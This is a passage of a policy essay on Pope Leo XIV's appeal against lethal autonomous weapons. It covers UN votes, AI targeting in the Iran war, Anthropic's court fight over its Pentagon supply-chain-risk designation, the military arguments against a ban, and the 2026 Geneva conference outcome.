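| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| Assembly, 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
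| Committee, 2024 | Military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| Assembly, 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| Assembly, 2025 | Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| Assembly, 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |

The Biden administration's votes committed it to very little. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons set up two days of consultations in New York, open to every UN member. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few heavily armed states had forced the resolution's sponsors to narrow it. Russia still voted against the resolution, objecting that it aimed to undermine the talks in Geneva.

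In 2025 the United States voted with Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea against the resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The new text asked the CCW's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", a phrase that may have bothered American officials. In other respects the text was weaker than the previous year's. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) pointed out that it arranged no further consultations.

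The United States did not support the resolution on military AI, although it only set up informal discussions in Geneva and the country had supported a similar one under Biden. The change probably reflected the administration's broader opposition to UN involvement in AI rather than the resolution's wording. By then it was resisting almost any UN role in the field, including the scientific panel it voted against the following February.

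The United States, Britain, France and Russia opposed the General Assembly resolution demanding that people keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Biden had agreed with Xi in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers can accept this principle among themselves and still object when the General Assembly tells them how to run their forces.

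### AI in the war with Iran

Leo had been criticising the American and Israeli war with Iran for weeks before he published the encyclical, so reporters linked its paragraphs on weapons to that criticism. AFP reported his alarm at AI-directed weaponry alongside his clash with the White House over the war. Decode39's *Leo XIV warns against AI-driven warfare* contrasted his message with the administration's push for faster innovation in AI and defence.

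American commanders said in March that AI tools were helping them sort large amounts of data in the campaign, and that people still made the final decisions about what to strike. If that is accurate, the tools were not autonomous weapons. They would have complied with the Pentagon's directive, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered them.

It is harder to say whether they would have satisfied Leo. He wants an aware and responsible person in control, but software can produce targets faster than anyone can examine them. An officer who approves a long list in a few minutes has made the final decision only formally. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened in Iran, because the armed forces do not publish how long their officers spend on each target or how often they reject the software's advice. As part of a wider dispute, Leo criticized the war itself and lethal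 AI in general, and American officials did not answer him on the details of targeting.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic asked for assurances that the US armed forces would not use Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages military contractors from using its products.

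Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

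The government's concern about control is reasonable. A military that depends on a supplier's software needs to know that the supplier will not disable it during an operation, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. But the government could have addressed that concern by buying from another supplier. The designation went further by putting pressure on Anthropic's other customers.

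A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They based their argument on the Church's teaching that only people may make lethal decisions and that mass surveillance violates human dignity. They wrote as scholars and did not speak for the American bishops or the Holy See.

Their position differs slightly from the company's. Dario Amodei said in February that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out that they might one day be necessary for national defence. Better engineering could remove his objection but would not answer Leo's. The dispute is still a fair illustration of what happens without public rules. The limits on a weapon depended on a clause in a contract, and the government punished the company for insisting on it.

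### The military case against a ban

Officers who want autonomous weapons usually start with the problem of radio jamming. A pilot far from the front steers an ordinary attack drone over a radio link that the enemy can jam, as both sides have done constantly in Ukraine. A drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop. Speed also matters, because nobody can aim by hand at dozens of missiles arriving together, and navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades.

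Most supporters of a treaty accept missile defences, which fire at objects rather than people. A drone that loses contact with its operator because of jamming is a more difficult case. If a person chose a particular tank and the drone only completes the attack, a treaty could treat that as human control. But if the drone searches an area for anything that looks like a tank, a machine has selected the people inside as targets. Negotiators would have to distinguish between these two kinds of drone, and a manufacturer might be able to turn the first into the second with a software update.

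Autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because a machine does not panic, seek revenge or fire early to save itself. That depends on how well the software recognises a wounded soldier, a surrendering one or a farmer with a rifle, and armies seldom release test results. The Holy See replies in a position paper that telling combatants from civilians and judging whether an attack is proportionate require "unique and irreplaceable human virtues". If machines do make fewer errors, people who think outcomes matter most will find this unconvincing.

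The US bishops call reducing the danger to soldiers "a laudable goal", but worry that governments will start more wars if they expect few casualties at home. Remote-controlled drones and cruise missiles raise the same worry, so it is a reason for caution about a whole range of weapons, not only autonomous ones.

American officials can point out that Russia opposes binding rules, that China abstained in 2025, and that an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs an operator. A country that complied with a treaty could therefore face an enemy that did not. Nobody has a good technical solution to this problem yet. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments have often restricted weapons they could not fully monitor, and that an arms race is also dangerous. The Holy See warned in its paper that the algorithms of opposing forces might interact in unforeseen ways and set off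 a rapid escalation. That risk should alarm military commanders as much as clergy, because commanders would lose control of the battle.

### Leo's appeal and the November conference

In early September 2026, a group of government experts representing nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition removed one long-standing excuse for delay, that governments could not regulate something they had not defined. The convention's members were due to decide what to do with the text at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

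Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had renewed their appeal in August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". On 30 October Leo addressed the conference's members directly. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he encouraged them "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". He also said that a reliable system serving people was worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody could foresee or control.

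On the same day, Leo asked for "effective international institutions" with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people AI has harmed. This was more specific than the encyclical's request for negotiated rules. He also opposed granting AI legal personhood because victims would then confront "a faceless entity" instead of someone they could hold responsible, the same concern as in his first condition for military AI.

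Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama brought a proposal to open negotiations. Guterres supported them in a video message, asking for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

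The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia resisted more firmly, and Stanciuc wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that it had blocked formal negotiations. The talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

| Question | The seven countries | United States | Outcome |
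|---|---|---|---|
| What should members do next? | Open negotiations | Work towards an agreement | "Elaborate" a possible agreement |
| By when? | As soon as possible | Within five years | By 2028 |
| Would the result be binding? | Yes | No | Undecided |

The Americans did not get everything they wanted, as the members chose two years over five and kept a binding protocol possible. A diplomat who attended said the military powers had imposed "many obstacles" to a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

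Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments had settled for a fourteenth year of discussion. Their impatience is understandable, because a ban becomes harder to negotiate once armies rely on a weapon. Activists told reporters that drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in a few conflicts, though armies had not yet deployed them widely. Still, the outcome was slightly more than further talks. The government experts had been drafting elements of an agreement under a mandate that ran out in 2026. The members extended the work to 2028, and they now have an agreed definition to build on.

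Leo probably did not affect the result. About 100 governments already agreed with him, and the three leading opponents did not move towards a ban after he spoke. His appeal may have helped diplomats from countries with many Catholics, such as Brazil and Mexico, defend their position at home. ICN's *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race* reported that he called for an end to both at his weekly audience on 25 November.

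On 19 November, while US diplomats were resisting binding rules in Geneva, Trump and Xi reached their understanding on keeping humans involved in major military decisions. The administration evidently did not object to human control in principle, but it preferred making a general promise to one rival over accepting a legal duty that 127 other governments could hold it to.

### What a treaty without the United States would do

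Governments that want a ban could avoid the convention's consensus rule by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as the landmine negotiators did. How many would join is uncertain, because fewer countries have supported the stronger commitments. The General Assembly's resolution won 164 votes in 2025, but about 100 countries supported binding rules in Geneva, and only 42 said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft.

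Most of the major military powers would stay out of a ban. Besides the United States, Russia and Israel, the countries that abstained in 2025 included China; Türkiye, which exports armed drones to many countries; and Poland, which has already left the landmine treaty. A ban without these countries would not have protected anyone in Ukraine or Iran.

Such a treaty could still be useful. Members would have to keep the weapons out of their armed forces, and they could forbid their companies to make or export them, which would reduce the supply to smaller armies and armed groups. Manufacturers in the United States might design systems with an operator in control in order to sell to those members. European members of NATO would have to consider what American forces could do from bases on their territory. Lawyers, courts, journalists and officers would have an agreed definition of human control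 that they could apply to any army.

Disapproval would probably limit the use of autonomous weapons less than it limited the use of landmines. Anyone can photograph a mine or the person it has maimed, but a victim of an autonomous drone looks like a victim of any other drone, and the attacker can always claim that someone was at the controls. The records that Leo's first condition implies would be as important as the ban, because without them nobody could prove a violation.

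Waiting for the United States also has a drawback, because the two years end in 2028, while Trump is still president, and any member will be able to block a binding protocol then, just as Russia did this time. Countries that want binding rules could use the two years to finish a complete text in Geneva, where American and Russian officers can explain what they consider workable. If a member uses the consensus rule to block it again, those countries would at least have a text ready to sign.
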